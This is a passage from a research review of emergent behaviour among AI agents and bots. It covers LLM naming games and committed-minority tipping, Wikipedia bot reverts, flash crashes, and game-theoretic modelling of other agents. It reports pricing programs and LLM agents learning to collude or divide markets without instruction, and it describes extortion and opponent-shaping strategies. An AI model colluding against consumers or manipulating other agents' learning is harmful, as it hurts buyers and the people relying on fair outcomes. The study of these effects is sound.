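Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, objected that the agents might be reproducing what they had learned about such games from their training text. They showed the rules to 14 models, ten times each, and asked whether the set-up resembled any known theory. Most models recognized a coordination game and said that the best move after a success is to repeat it. They were less reliable at predicting that everyone would converge. Barrie and Törnberg also noted that after a match, the simulation's code deleted all of an agent's other words, which they thought made repetition trivial.

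Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, asked models whether the prompt described one opponent or a population, and every answer was one opponent. If agents simply stuck with whatever word first succeeded, different pairs would stick with different words, the population would never agree, and committed agents could not overturn an established word. Knowledge of the game also doesn't determine which word will win. Llama 3 populations developed a collective preference even between random six-character strings, a preference they could not have learned from a textbook.

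The reply is convincing about the population but less so about the individual agents. A model trained on text about coordination games may well have learned to repeat a success and copy its partner after a failure, and these habits could produce both agreement and tipping points. But in the minimal naming game, researchers give the agents their rule, and the consensus still comes from interaction. If language models got their rule from training text, that would explain why each agent plays sensibly, but not which word wins or how many dissenters it takes to replace it.

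In a later replication, *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, Bin Tareaf (2026) tested twelve open-weight models, all small enough to run on one consumer graphics card. Ten of the models formed conventions in a naming game with 24 agents and ten names. A model's ability to identify an experiment from its instructions did not predict its behaviour.

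But six of the models reached agreement after 50 games, the earliest point at which the test could detect it. Bin Tareaf had detailed records for five of these, and in all five, the agents matched on the first name in the list in each of the first twenty games. They had nothing to negotiate because they had all made the same choice from the start.

Bin Tareaf then gave every agent its own shuffled list, as Flint Ashery and colleagues had done from the beginning. The same five models now took between 75 and 129 games to converge, so some negotiation took place, but the minimal naming game took a median of 2,076. All five models still converged on the same name, which suggests that they shared a preference for the name itself.

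Small changes to the prompt could also decide whether a convention formed at all. One model formed conventions in 90% of runs when the prompt described the agent's persona in a sentence, but in none when it gave the same information in a table. Another never formed one until Bin Tareaf gave the agents a self-interested persona. The effect of committed minorities again varied by model. Two models switched to the minority's convention when it made up 20% of the group, five needed 30% or more, and two never switched at any level up to 40%. A result from one model or one prompt is therefore weak evidence about language-model agents in general.

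### Larger groups and uneven networks

Running thousands of language-model agents is expensive, but an agent that chooses between two words and remembers five games can have only 1,365 different memories. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, therefore recorded how likely four models were to choose each word given each memory. They checked that simulations using these probabilities closely matched games between live models, then simulated large populations the same way.

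They used eleven pairs of words connected with social stereotypes, such as "her" and "his". Playing the game could create a preference where single agents had none, or strengthen or reverse one they already had. For example, single Llama 3.1 agents preferred "straight" to "gay", but populations of six or more favoured "gay".

As populations grew, the outcome became more predictable. When GPT-4o agents chose between "White" and "African", the share of populations that settled on "African" rose from 63% to 100%. In a small group, a few early chance matches can put either word into most agents' memories. In a large group, these chance effects average out, and a slight bias in how agents respond to their memories decides the result. The population size at which only one outcome remained ranged from two to about 10,000 agents, depending on the model and the words. A few large Llama populations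 never agreed on a word.

*In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026) argues that a regularity, such as agents settling on one word, isn't a norm if repeated runs always produce the same one, and calls it "social scaffolding" instead. It also points out that researchers already knew that rewarding agents for matching each other produces conventions, so these experiments cannot show where the norms of language models come from.

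Agents may keep to a word to match others even if every population ends up with the same word, so counting the possible outcomes is not enough. One way to check is to start the whole population on the other word. Flint Ashery and colleagues did this with the words Q and M, starting populations on Q. With three models, the populations stayed on Q, so their agents do keep to a word because the others use it. Llama 3.1 populations switched to M by themselves, so M is better described as that model's default. In their calculations for very large populations, both words are likewise stable once established for some models and word pairs, while only the favoured word is stable for others.

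In all these experiments any agent could meet any other. Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026), in *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, used the same recorded probabilities but placed between 1,000 and 100,000 agents on fixed networks. When each agent had only four partners, agreement took up to twelve times as long. The network occasionally changed which option the agents agreed on. Populations of 100,000 GPT-4o agents, choosing between "she" and "he", always settled on "she" when everyone could meet but always on "he" when each agent had four partners.

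On the most uneven network, about half of the 10,000 agents had four or five links, while a few had up to 100. Passaro and colleagues measured how large a committed minority had to be to overturn a convention there:

| Position of the committed agents | Median share needed |
|---|---|
| Agents with the most links | 3% |
| Random agents | 16% |
| Agents with the fewest links | 35% |

This is probably partly because well-connected agents play more games, so a committed agent with many connections contradicts the convention more often. For most of the models, populations on networks were also easier to tip than fully mixed populations, where everyone could meet. Tests on fully mixed populations may therefore make a convention look more secure than it would be in practice.

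### Agreeing on a protocol

Agents that work together have to agree on more than one word. If one agent asks another for weather data, both need to know what the request contains, how the reply is laid out, and whether temperatures are in Celsius or Fahrenheit. Language-model agents can settle these details in ordinary English, but then every message requires running the model, which is expensive, and English is ambiguous. A fixed format costs less and is more precise, but it covers only what its designers foresaw.

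Marro, La Malfa and colleagues (2024), in *A Scalable Communication Protocol for Networks of Large Language Models*, designed a system called Agora in which agents can move from one to the other. It relies on *protocol documents*, which are plain-text descriptions of how to format a certain kind of message and what each part means. Suppose agent A often needs forecasts from agent B:

1. A sends its first requests in English, and B uses its language model to answer them.
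2. As the requests become frequent, the two agents negotiate a protocol document. It might specify that a request gives a city and a date, and that a reply gives the temperature in Celsius.
3. Each agent's model writes a short program that follows the document.
4. A's later requests include the document's *hash*, a short code computed from its text. B uses the hash to find the right program and replies without running its model.
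5. If a program fails, the agents go back to English.

Agents can pass protocol documents on, so two agents that have never met may already share a protocol. Marro and colleagues tried Agora on a network of 100 agents, which developed protocols for complex tasks without human help, at about a fifth of the cost of using only English. *Beyond Message Passing* (2026), a review of agent communication protocols, describes the process as a gradual move from free conversation to fully specified exchanges.

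Unlike a word in the naming game, a protocol document is something agents negotiate explicitly and write down. Later agents can keep using it, so it comes close to an institution, though a modest one, because an agent that ignores it faces only a slower or costlier exchange. Marro and colleagues set the rules for negotiating and sharing documents, and agents have a reason to adopt the documents because they lower costs. Researchers could test how much the agents themselves contribute by giving several separate networks the same tasks and comparing the documents. If each network settled on a different but equally workable format, and newcomers adopted the local one, the format would be a convention.

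Engineers write most standards for communication between agents. Google released the Agent2Agent protocol, or A2A, in April 2025 and transferred it that June to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit organisation that hosts shared software projects. Under A2A, an agent publishes a "card" that lists its skills and how to reach it, and other agents can then send it tasks in a standard form. If thousands of agents format their tasks identically, it is because the engineers who write and revise A2A agreed on the format. But agents can still decide much of what they write inside a message, and they could develop their own conventions there.

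## What happened when simple bots met in open systems?

In the naming game, researchers chose which agents took part and which ones met. On Wikipedia and stock exchanges, many people have released programs independently, and nobody designed the resulting population. Researchers who study these systems work more like field biologists, because they have years of records but can rarely rerun events.

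### Ten years of bots on Wikipedia

Volunteers write bots to do repetitive work on Wikipedia, such as fixing links, checking spelling and removing vandalism. Tsvetkova, García-Gavilanes and colleagues (2016), in *Even Good Bots Fight*, studied how often these bots undid one another's edits in 13 language editions between 2001 and 2010. They computed a hash of the full text of every version of each article. If a hash matched that of an earlier version, somebody had restored that version. The researchers counted this as a *revert* of whoever had made the first edit after the earlier version.

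| English Wikipedia | Bots reverting bots | People reverting people |
|---|---|---|
| Average reverts per editor | 105 | 3 |
| Reverts as a share of edits | 0.2% | 7.9% |
| Pairs in which each reverted the other | 46% | 9% |

Bots reverted each other far more often than people did, as the first row shows, but they also made far more edits. Per edit, they reverted each other much less often. The third row shows a more surprising difference. When one person reverted another, the other seldom reverted them back, but almost half the pairs of bots reverted each other. Their reverts were typically about a month apart, and some pairs continued for years. Tsvetkova and colleagues concluded that bots designed to cooperate "may end up in continuous disagreement".

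Bots on Portuguese Wikipedia also reverted other bots far more often than those on German Wikipedia, an average of 185 times each compared with 24, mostly because the Portuguese bots made more edits. In smaller editions, the reverts within a pair of bots were more evenly balanced. The paper suggests that bots, like people, may behave differently in different cultural environments. But it also reports that the same few bots made most of the reverts in every edition, and that most of these bots maintained links between languages. Differences in the work available to them could explain much of the variation without cultural differences.

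### Conflict or maintenance?

Geiger and Halfaker (2017), in *Operationalizing Conflict and Cooperation between Automated Software Agents in Wikipedia*, built a new dataset covering seven Wikipedia editions up to 2016 and investigated individual cases. One concerned the English article on relations between Japan and the United States. The article has dozens of alternative titles, each a *redirect*, a page that only sends readers to the article.

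1. One of these redirects pointed to the article's title at the time, which had a dash without spaces.
2. In February 2009 an editor moved the article to a title with spaces around the dash. The redirect now led only to another redirect.
3. Within five hours, a bot called Xqbot pointed it straight to the new title.
4. Later that year, another editor moved the article back to the title without spaces.
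5. A second bot, DarknessBot, pointed the redirect to that title.

DarknessBot's edit restored the redirect's text to the version before Xqbot's edit, so it was a revert. Yet both bots were running the same code to do the same job, and each edit was correct when it was made. Any disagreement was between the people who renamed the article.

Geiger and Halfaker found that repairing redirects and updating links between languages accounted for 95.8% of the reverts between bots in articles. The largest burst came in March 2013, when a bot called Addbot undid 146,614 contributions by other bots in 20 days. Wikipedia had just moved its language links to a central database, and Addbot had permission to delete the old ones.

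The two studies also measured reciprocity differently. Tsvetkova and colleagues counted a pair as reciprocal if each bot had reverted the other anywhere in the edition. Two bots that repair redirects on thousands of pages can easily meet that condition without ever reverting each other on the same page. Geiger and Halfaker looked for a revert in return on the same page and found none for 93.9% of the reverts. Half of the reverts undid an edit that was more than two months old.

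They did find some real conflicts, with a variety of causes:

| Bots | What the log shows | Cause | Did the owners disagree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| RussBot and Cydebot | A short exchange over categories | An administrator updated one bot's instructions but not the other's | No |
| AnomieBOT and CyberBot II | 396 reverts on 15 pages | A bug made CyberBot II delete references that it should have repaired | No |
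| Mathbot and FrescoBot | 41 reverts in two and a half years | Mathbot wrote links in a long form that FrescoBot shortened | No |
| Mathbot and several link-fixing bots | The same links repeatedly changed and restored | The owners wanted different things from lists of mathematical topics | Yes |

To estimate how common such conflicts were, Geiger and Halfaker sorted the reverts by the short summaries that bots leave with their edits and checked samples by hand. They estimated that about 0.5% of reverts between bots in articles were real conflicts, with an upper limit of 4%.

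These figures depend on the summaries, which record what a bot's owner meant it to do. For example, CyberBot II kept reporting that it was rescuing sources while it was deleting them. The figures also depend on the judgement of two long-standing Wikipedia contributors, one of whom worked for the foundation that runs the site. They published their code and data so others could check the results. Their evidence that most reverts were routine is strong, but they go too far in describing the bots as collaborating. Xqbot and DarknessBot neither cooperated nor fought, because neither took any account of the other.

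Suppose researchers made a copy of Wikipedia in which the bots kept running but no people made edits. The redirect bots would finish any outstanding repairs and stop, so people's decisions drive that pattern. Two pairs, AnomieBOT with CyberBot II and Mathbot with FrescoBot, would continue indefinitely. Their patterns can be attributed to the bots, because they need no further human action and none of the owners wanted them. Mathbot and the link-fixing bots would also continue, but they were carrying out a dispute between their owners. Researchers would have to read the owners' messages to one another to discover this. The owners argued for two months and wrote 17,500 words before they agreed to keep separate lists.

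Geiger and Halfaker recommend studying each bot and its developer as a single unit. This works well for explaining how conflicts end, since developers repaired the bots and negotiated on their behalf, but less well for explaining how some conflicts begin. The owners of Mathbot and FrescoBot had no quarrel, so a researcher would not have expected the reverts between their bots.

### Price jumps too fast for people

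On 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index of US shares fell by about 900 points in less than five minutes, then recovered most of the loss in the next fifteen. The data firm Nanex later discovered that individual shares often had smaller and much faster crashes. Johnson, Zhao and colleagues (2012), in *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology*, counted 18,520 such crashes and upward spikes between 2006 and 2011. They included an event if the price moved at least ten times in the same direction, by more than 0.8% in total, within 1.5 seconds. They published a later version in 2013 as *Abrupt rise of new machine ecology beyond human response time*.

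Johnson and colleagues argued that the shortest events came from a market in which only machines had time to act. Events that lasted more than a second fitted a *power law*, a distribution in which doubling the size of an event always divides its frequency by the same factor. The fit began to fail when the researchers included crashes shorter than about 650 milliseconds or spikes shorter than about 950. For comparison, a chess grandmaster needs about 650 milliseconds to notice that her king is in checkmate.

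They explained the change with a model in which traders choose strategies based on recent price movements. A trader that considers the last *m* movements has 2<sup>m+1</sup> distinct strategies to choose from. Fast programs have to be simple, so *m* is small and many of them end up with the same strategy. Johnson and colleagues give formulas for the typical size of price movements. With 1,000 traders, these produce the following results, in the model's own units:

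| Movements considered (*m*) | Strategies | Traders per strategy | Typical price movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 16 | 62.5 | 144 to 204 |
| 10 | 2,048 | 0.5 | about 23 |

Traders who share one strategy all buy or sell together, while the purchases and sales of traders with many different strategies largely cancel out. Similarly, programs choosing between two computers swung back and forth between them if they all judged the load in the same way. Variety makes both models more stable. Johnson and colleagues calculated that adding traders with random strategies would make the jumps smaller by a factor of up to √2, and that adding traders who oppose the most popular strategies would reduce them much more.

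The model fits the data, but so does at least one other explanation. An exchange keeps a list of standing offers at each price. Suppose people are offering to buy 100 shares at $100.00, another 100 at $99.90, and so on down to $99.00. One order to sell 1,100 shares would take all the offers in turn. The log would show a rapid series of trades at falling prices, much as it would if many programs had reacted to one another.

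Braun, Fiegen and colleagues (2017), in *Impact and Recovery Process of Mini Flash Crashes*, tried to separate these cases by examining the best standing offer. If it jumps in one step, a single order probably took everything in between, whereas many small steps make many small orders more likely. They found 5,529 events in large US companies' shares in 2007 and 2008. In 57% of crashes and 60% of spikes, one order moved the best offer by at least 0.5%. In more than 40% of all events, one order was enough to meet the 0.8% threshold. A person could have placed any of these orders. The study's main weakness is that its records were accurate only to the second, although many of the events lasted a fraction of a second.

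Regulation may have contributed. *High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes* (Golub, Keane and Poon, 2012) covers 5,140 events from four volatile months. US rules protected only the best offer on each exchange. A trader using an *intermarket sweep order* could take the best offers everywhere, then keep taking worse and worse offers on one exchange while better ones remained elsewhere. Such orders started about 68% of the events. In October 2008, for example, a run of 58 trades cut the price of Goldman Sachs shares by 1.6% in less than 400 milliseconds, and all but the first trade were labelled as sweep orders.

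*Ultrafast Extreme Events* (Henrichs, Heckens and Guhr, 2025) extended Braun's analysis to 2014 and 2021, with much more precise timing. Price jumps tended to be larger when fewer shares had changed hands, and the gap between buying and selling prices widened before an event began. This suggests that the events happen when there are few standing offers. Henrichs and colleagues found similar patterns in years with different proportions of machine trading, and argued that it makes no difference whether people or machines are responsible. But they had no record of who placed or cancelled the offers, and the gap would also have widened if fast programs had withdrawn their offers in response to one another.

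Studies that distinguish between types of trader come closer to the cause:

- Brogaard, Carrion and colleagues (2018), in *High frequency trading and extreme price movements*, found little evidence that fast traders caused the movements. On average they traded against them, which steadied the price. When several shares moved at once, however, the fast traders mostly added to the pressure.
- The FCA, Britain's financial regulator, examined UK shares from January 2014 to June 2015. The firms that appeared to drive the extreme movements were mainly ones that traded on behalf of clients, though some may have used similar technology to the fast traders.
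- Desagre, Laly and Petitjean (2025), in *Revisiting the trading activity of high-frequency trading firms around ultra-fast flash events*, found no evidence that fast traders started the shocks, but found that they made them worse. *High-frequency trading during flash crashes* also reports that they made crashes worse, and that slower traders stepped in to buy.

On this evidence, fast programs amplify some price jumps but probably don't start most of them. A jump caused by one large order can be explained without machines reacting to one another. But the amplification involves traders reacting to one another, and could be a collective effect. Johnson and colleagues' crowding model might describe it, but the studies of who traded did not test whether the programs shared strategies. Johnson and colleagues wrote that deciding between explanations might require data on who made each trade.

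### Programs that learn to keep prices high

Many sellers also use programs to set prices. When two rival programs both charge high prices, an experiment can show whether they are colluding, but a price record alone can't.

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, simulated competing sellers that used *Q-learning*, a form of learning by trial and error. A Q-learning program keeps a table of how much profit it expects in the long run from each price in each situation, where the situation might be the prices that everyone charged last time. It usually chooses the price with the highest estimate and sometimes tries another. After each round, it updates the estimate for the price it chose:

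new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit + δ × best estimate in the new situation)

Here α sets how fast the program learns, and δ sets how much it values profit in the next round compared with profit now.

To see how such programs could sustain high prices, suppose that two sellers can each charge a high or a low price, with these profits:

| Seller's own price | Profit if the rival charges high | Profit if the rival charges low |
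|---|---|---|
| High | 10 | 2 |
| Low | 14 | 6 |

In a single round, the low price earns more whatever the rival does, so both sellers should charge it and earn 6 each. But suppose the rival responds to a price cut by charging the low price for two rounds before returning to the high one. A seller that cuts its price then earns 14, 6 and 6 over three rounds, or 26 in total, when it could have earned 30 by keeping its price high. If each round's profit is worth δ times as much as the previous round's, the seller gains 4 now from the cut and loses 4δ + 4δ² later. The punishment therefore deters it only if δ is above about 0.62.

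High prices could also result from poor learning, if the programs had never learned that undercutting is profitable. A researcher can test for this by forcing one program to cut its price and watching how the other responds. If the other program had merely learned badly, the researcher would have no particular reason to expect it to retaliate. Calvano and colleagues found that their programs consistently learned to charge above the competitive level without communicating. The programs punished price cuts for a limited time, then gradually returned to high prices. The result held when the sellers had different costs, when there were more of them, and when conditions were uncertain.

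Unlike the redirect bots, these sellers respond to a rival's actions. The high price resembles a norm, since breaking it brings a penalty. The programs need no concept of a rule or model of the rival's goals to do this. They store only prices and expected profits in their tables, so they remain at order zero.

This is harder to show in real markets. In their 2024 review, Tsvetkova and colleagues report that observational studies of petrol stations and online shops support the experiments. But they also describe other ways in which pricing programs can weaken competition. For example, better demand forecasts can help an existing cartel hold together, and prices can rise when some sellers have more advanced pricing technology than others. A rise in prices after sellers adopt such programs therefore does not prove that the programs have learned to punish one another. Researchers would also need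 to see how the programs respond when one seller cuts its price.

Language-model agents may have other ways to avoid competing. *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), by Lin and colleagues, describes agents that compete over several products and divide the markets between them. If each agent leaves one product to its rival, neither has to punish the other, and the outcome looks like ordinary specialisation. Researchers could check whether it is by giving the agents identical costs and repeating the experiment. If the agents still divided the products, but which agent took which product changed between runs, costs could not explain the division.

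Language models' training data probably also includes text about cartels. As in the naming game, researchers would therefore need to record each agent's choice, here its price, before it has any information about its rival.

In Calvano's simulations, no owner adjusted the prices, and the programs had no instruction to collude. The high prices therefore count as the programs' own behavior under the test that separated the Wikipedia cases. But a company using such programs would have much less reason to intervene than the owners of Mathbot and FrescoBot did, because it would earn more from the high prices.

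## What changes when agents model one another?

Calvano's pricing programs learn how a rival responds to a price cut by cutting prices many times and recording the profits. A program that could estimate its rival's costs and goals might predict the response before trying a cut. This ability matters most in situations an agent has never encountered, because a record of the past is little help there.

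Psychologists call the ability to attribute beliefs and desires to others *theory of mind*. Computer scientists say a program has theory of mind if it models others at order one or above.

### One step ahead of the others

In a guessing game that economists use to study such predictions, every player picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two thirds of the average wins. Order-zero players with no past rounds to go on pick at random, so they average about 50. Players at higher orders assume that everyone else reasons one step less deeply than they do:

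| Order of modelling | Average it expects | Number it picks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | no expectation | 50 on average |
| 1 | 50 | 33.3 |
| 2 | 33.3 | 22.2 |
| 3 | 22.2 | 14.8 |

A player who continued this reasoning forever would pick 0. It is the only number where, if everyone picks it, nobody can do better by changing. But 0 is a bad choice in a group whose members have not reasoned that far.

Suppose nine players reason at order one and pick 33.3. A tenth player at order two picks 22.2, which brings two thirds of the average to 21.5, so the tenth player wins easily. It would still win at orders three and four, but by smaller margins. At order five it would pick 6.6 and lose, because two thirds of the average would be 20.4, which is closer to 33.3. The tenth player does best by reasoning one step further than the others, so it needs an estimate of how far they reason.

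### Beliefs about another agent's beliefs

Engineers often describe a single agent in an uncertain world as a *partially observable Markov decision process*, or POMDP. The agent cannot see the true state of the world, so it assigns a probability to each possible state. It updates these probabilities after every observation and chooses the action with the highest expected reward over time. If other agents are present, an ordinary POMDP treats them as noise in the environment.

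Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi (2005), in *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings*, extended this to the *interactive POMDP*. Agent *i* now assigns probabilities to combinations of a state of the world and a model of the other agent, *j*:

IS<sub>i</sub> = S × M<sub>j</sub>

Here *S* is the set of states of the world and *M<sub>j</sub>* the set of possible models of *j*. A model can be as simple as a list of how often *j* takes each action. It can also include what *j* wants, what *j* can observe and what *j* believes, perhaps including beliefs about *i*. After each round, agent *i* updates its probabilities in four steps:

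1. For each model of *j*, it works out what *j* would have done.
2. It predicts how both agents' actions would have changed the world.
3. It works out what *j* would then have observed, and how *j*'s beliefs would have changed.
4. It raises the probability of the combinations that fit its own latest observation and lowers the rest.

Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi illustrate this with two agents that face the same two doors. One door hides a prize worth 10 points, and the other hides a tiger that takes 100 points from an agent. An agent can give up 1 point to listen for the tiger, but what it hears has a 15% chance of indicating the wrong door. Whenever either agent opens a door, the game places the tiger at random again. The agents cannot see each other, but an agent that listens can also hear, with 90% accuracy, whether a door creaks.

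Suppose *i* hears a growl from the left in two rounds running, and a creak in the second round. With the payoffs and error rates above, an agent that treats *j* as noise and an agent that models *j* should act differently:

- If *i* assumes that *j* opens each door in 10% of rounds, the creak means a 70% chance that *j* opened a door and the tiger moved. The chance that the tiger is on the left is then just under 90%. Opening the right-hand door would lose 1.4 on average, so *i* does better to pay 1 and listen again.
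- If *i* models *j*, it can work out that *j* had heard only one growl by then. Opening a door on that evidence would lose 6.5 on average, so *j* would not have done it, and the creak was a false alarm. The chance that the tiger is on the left is 97%, and opening the right-hand door earns 6.7 on average.

The two agents have the same observations, but the second infers more from them because it has a model of why *j* would open a door.

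Modeling other agents in this way takes a lot of computation. If *i* considers *M* models of *j*, each of which includes *M* models of *i*, and so on for *l* levels, the number of planning problems grows as *M<sup>l</sup>*. With ten models per level, an agent has about 10 problems to solve at level one, 100 at level two and 1,000 at level three, and each problem is itself hard. In *Monte Carlo Sampling Methods for Approximating Interactive POMDPs*, Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz reduced the computation by tracking a random sample of possible beliefs at each level. This makes beliefs easier to update but does not reduce the number of plans that the agent has to compare.

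Modelling other agents also has a limit that faster computers cannot remove. An agent that chose perfectly against every possible opponent would have to model opponents that were modelling it. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi compare the impossibility of such an agent to Gödel's incompleteness theorem. Any agent that stops at a fixed level of nested modelling can therefore meet an opponent whose strategy it fails to predict.

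### How much each further order gains

To measure what deeper modelling is worth, de Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij (2013), in *How much does it help to know what she knows you know?*, had simulated agents play four competitive games. The simplest was rock-paper-scissors. Suppose both players have mostly played paper so far:

| Order | Predicted move of the opponent | Reason | Reply |
|---|---|---|---|
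| 0 | Paper | It has mostly played paper | Scissors |
| 1 | Scissors | It expects me to play paper | Rock |
| 2 | Rock | It expects me to play scissors | Paper |
| 3 | Paper | It expects me to play rock | Scissors |

An agent does not know its opponent's order in advance, so it makes a prediction at every order available to it and keeps a confidence *c* in each. If the agent's learning speed is λ, a wrong prediction lowers *c* to (1 − λ)*c*, and a right one raises it to (1 − λ)*c* + λ. Confidence in a higher order rises only if the lower-order predictions for that move were wrong. An order-two agent can therefore play like an order-one agent when that works better.

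The table also shows a problem with the game. With only three moves, order three gives the same reply as order zero, so there is no room for a fourth idea. De Weerd and colleagues therefore added a version with five moves, each of which loses to exactly one other, and another in which each of the five loses to two others. In the fourth game, each player has tokens numbered 1 to 5 and bids one in each of five rounds. They matched each agent with an opponent one order lower:

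| Game | Order 1 against 0 | Order 2 against 1 | Order 3 against 2 | Order 4 against 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock-paper-scissors | Clear gain | Clear gain, slightly smaller | Small gain | No gain |
| Five moves, one winning reply | Clear gain | Clear gain | Small gain | No gain |
| Five moves, two winning replies | Smaller gain | Gain mainly for fast learners | Depends on learning speeds | Very small gain |
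| Bidding with tokens | Clear gain | Clear gain, slightly smaller | Marginal gain | No gain |

In rock-paper-scissors, an order-one agent beat an order-zero opponent on average as long as its learning speed was above 0.1. When orders three and four met, the faster learner usually won. The five-move games ruled out the explanation that rock-paper-scissors has too few moves for order three to give an advantage.

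De Weerd and colleagues attribute the small gain at order three to the opponent's reactions. Both agents begin by playing like order zero, then move up to order one and order two as their predictions succeed and fail. Once both play like order two, the order-two opponent can no longer predict anything, so it loses confidence in all its models, drops back to order zero, and starts moving up again. The order-three agent's better model helps only a little because the opponent keeps changing its strategy.

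Two results limit how far this generalises. Modelling worked less well when the opponent had two equally good replies, because its choice between them was unpredictable. In additional tests of simple games such as rock-paper-scissors, an agent gained more from a longer memory of its opponent's moves than from a model of the opponent's beliefs, although in the bidding game modelling brought benefits that memory did not.

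All four games are strictly competitive, so one agent's gain is the other's loss. De Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij (*Agent-based models for higher-order theory of mind*, 2014) found a similar pattern in trading, where both sides can gain. Order-one agents made better offers, and order-two agents did better still by considering the competing offers that others might make. Orders above two again added little.

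### Steering what another agent learns

So far, each agent has tried to predict how its opponent plays. If the opponent is learning, an agent can also influence what it learns. Foerster, Chen and colleagues designed a method for this, called LOLA, in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2017).

They tested it on the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, each agent loses 1 if both cooperate and 2 if both defect. If only one defects, it loses nothing and the other loses 3. An agent's strategy consists of five probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round.

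Let θ<sub>1</sub> and θ<sub>2</sub> be the two strategies, and V<sub>1</sub> and V<sub>2</sub> the long-run rewards that they produce. A *naive* learner adjusts θ<sub>1</sub> to increase V<sub>1</sub>(θ<sub>1</sub>, θ<sub>2</sub>), as if the other strategy were fixed. A LOLA learner instead adjusts θ<sub>1</sub> to increase

V<sub>1</sub>(θ<sub>1</sub>, θ<sub>2</sub> + Δθ<sub>2</sub>), where Δθ<sub>2</sub> = η ∂V<sub>2</sub>/∂θ<sub>2</sub>

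Δθ<sub>2</sub> is the change the other agent will make to θ<sub>2</sub> in its next update if it learns naively, and η is the size of its learning step. This change depends on θ<sub>1</sub>, so the LOLA learner, agent 1, can calculate how changing its own strategy would redirect the other agent's learning. Its update therefore adds a second term to the usual one. This term multiplies how much agent 1 would benefit from a change in θ<sub>2</sub> by how much agent 1 can affect the direction of that change.

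Suppose agent 2 defects most of the time. A naive agent 1 only loses points by cooperating, so it learns to defect too. But if agent 1 copied agent 2's last move, agent 2 would get cooperation in return whenever it cooperated, so its next learning step would be towards cooperating. Agent 1 benefits only after that step, so a naive learner does not take the benefit into account. Cooperating in the first round and then copying the other agent's last move is called *tit-for-tat*.

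Over 50 training runs, pairs of naive learners ended with an average reward of −1.98 per round, which is close to constant defection. Pairs of LOLA learners averaged −1.06. The measured probability of playing tit-for-tat was 81.0% for LOLA learners and 20.8% for naive ones. Foerster and colleagues also paired different kinds of learner, including a second-order version that assumes its opponent is using LOLA:

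| Learner | Reward against a naive learner | Reward against a LOLA learner |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | −1.99 | −1.54 |
| LOLA | −1.28 | −1.04 |
| Second-order LOLA | −1.46 | −1.17 |

LOLA is the best of the three choices against either opponent. A naive learner does better against LOLA than against another naive learner, although it gets less than the LOLA agent does. An extra order of modelling can make an agent do worse, as in de Weerd's games.

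These agents had exact access to each other's strategies. In a harder game, two agents, one red and one blue, collected red and blue coins, and an agent lost points when the other took a coin that matched the first agent's colour. Naive learners picked up coins of either colour. About 80% of the coins that LOLA learners collected were their own colour, but the share fell to about 60% when they had to estimate the other agent's strategy from its behaviour. Much of the benefit therefore depended on information that real agents would seldom have.

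Each LOLA learner also assumes that the other is naive, which is wrong when both use LOLA. *COLA* (2022) describes this behaviour as "arrogant", because each agent tries to shape the other's learning without accounting for the other's attempts to shape its own. As a result, LOLA learners can move away from stable outcomes that naive learners would have kept.

### Extortion by a player that has gone to lunch

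An agent can also exploit another's learning without modelling it at all. Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, use a version of the game in which both players earn 3 for cooperating and 1 for defecting. A lone defector earns 5 and its partner nothing. They proved that one player, X, can force a fixed relation between the two long-run scores, whatever the other player, Y, does:

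s<sub>X</sub> − 1 = χ (s<sub>Y</sub> − 1)

The factor χ is X's choice. If it is 3, X's gain over the score for mutual defection is always three times Y's. One strategy that achieves this needs to remember only the last round:

| Last round | X's chance of cooperating |
|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 11/13 (85%) |
| X cooperated, Y defected | 1/2 (50%) |
| X defected, Y cooperated | 7/26 (27%) |
| Both defected | 0 |

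If Y always defects, X soon does the same, and both earn 1. If Y always cooperates, X cooperates in 7 rounds out of 11 on average. Y then earns 3 × 7/11, or 1.91, which is the most it can get, and X earns 3.73, more than the 3 it would get from mutual cooperation. As Y learns to score higher, X's score therefore rises too. Press and Dyson ran numerical trials with a factor of 5, in which Y improved its strategy in small steps. In every trial, X ended up with the highest score that its strategy allows.

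A longer memory does not help Y. Press and Dyson proved that for any long-memory strategy Y might use, some strategy with a memory as short as X's gives both players the same scores. In rock-paper-scissors, memory was worth more than modelling because it let agents find patterns in each other's play, but here X's rule is fixed, and finding it does not let Y avoid its effect.

Press and Dyson wrote that only a player with a theory of mind can do better. If Y recognises that X might change its strategy, Y can refuse to cooperate, at a cost to both, until X offers fairer terms. The game then resembles the *ultimatum game*, in which one player proposes how to split a sum and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. But if X has fixed its strategy and is no longer paying attention, Y loses by refusing and never gets a better offer. Modelling X therefore helps Y only if the model is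 accurate, and even then Y may find that it should give in.

An experiment with people fits this account. *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* reports that extortionate programs earned more than generous ones when games were long and the human players knew they were playing against a computer. More than half of the extortionate programs averaged more than they would have earned through mutual cooperation.

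Extortion works poorly, however, when a whole population uses it. When two players both use the strategy above, each forces its own gain to be three times the other's. This is possible only if neither gains anything, so each earns 1. Tit-for-tat belongs to the same family of strategies, with a factor of 1 instead of 3.

### Programs that read each other's code

Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi assumed that agents cannot observe one another's models directly. Programs sometimes can, because one program can read another's code. Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, considered a prisoner's dilemma that takes place only once. Each player submits a program, which can read the other's program before choosing. Suppose both submit this one:

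*If the other program is identical to this one, cooperate. Otherwise, defect.*

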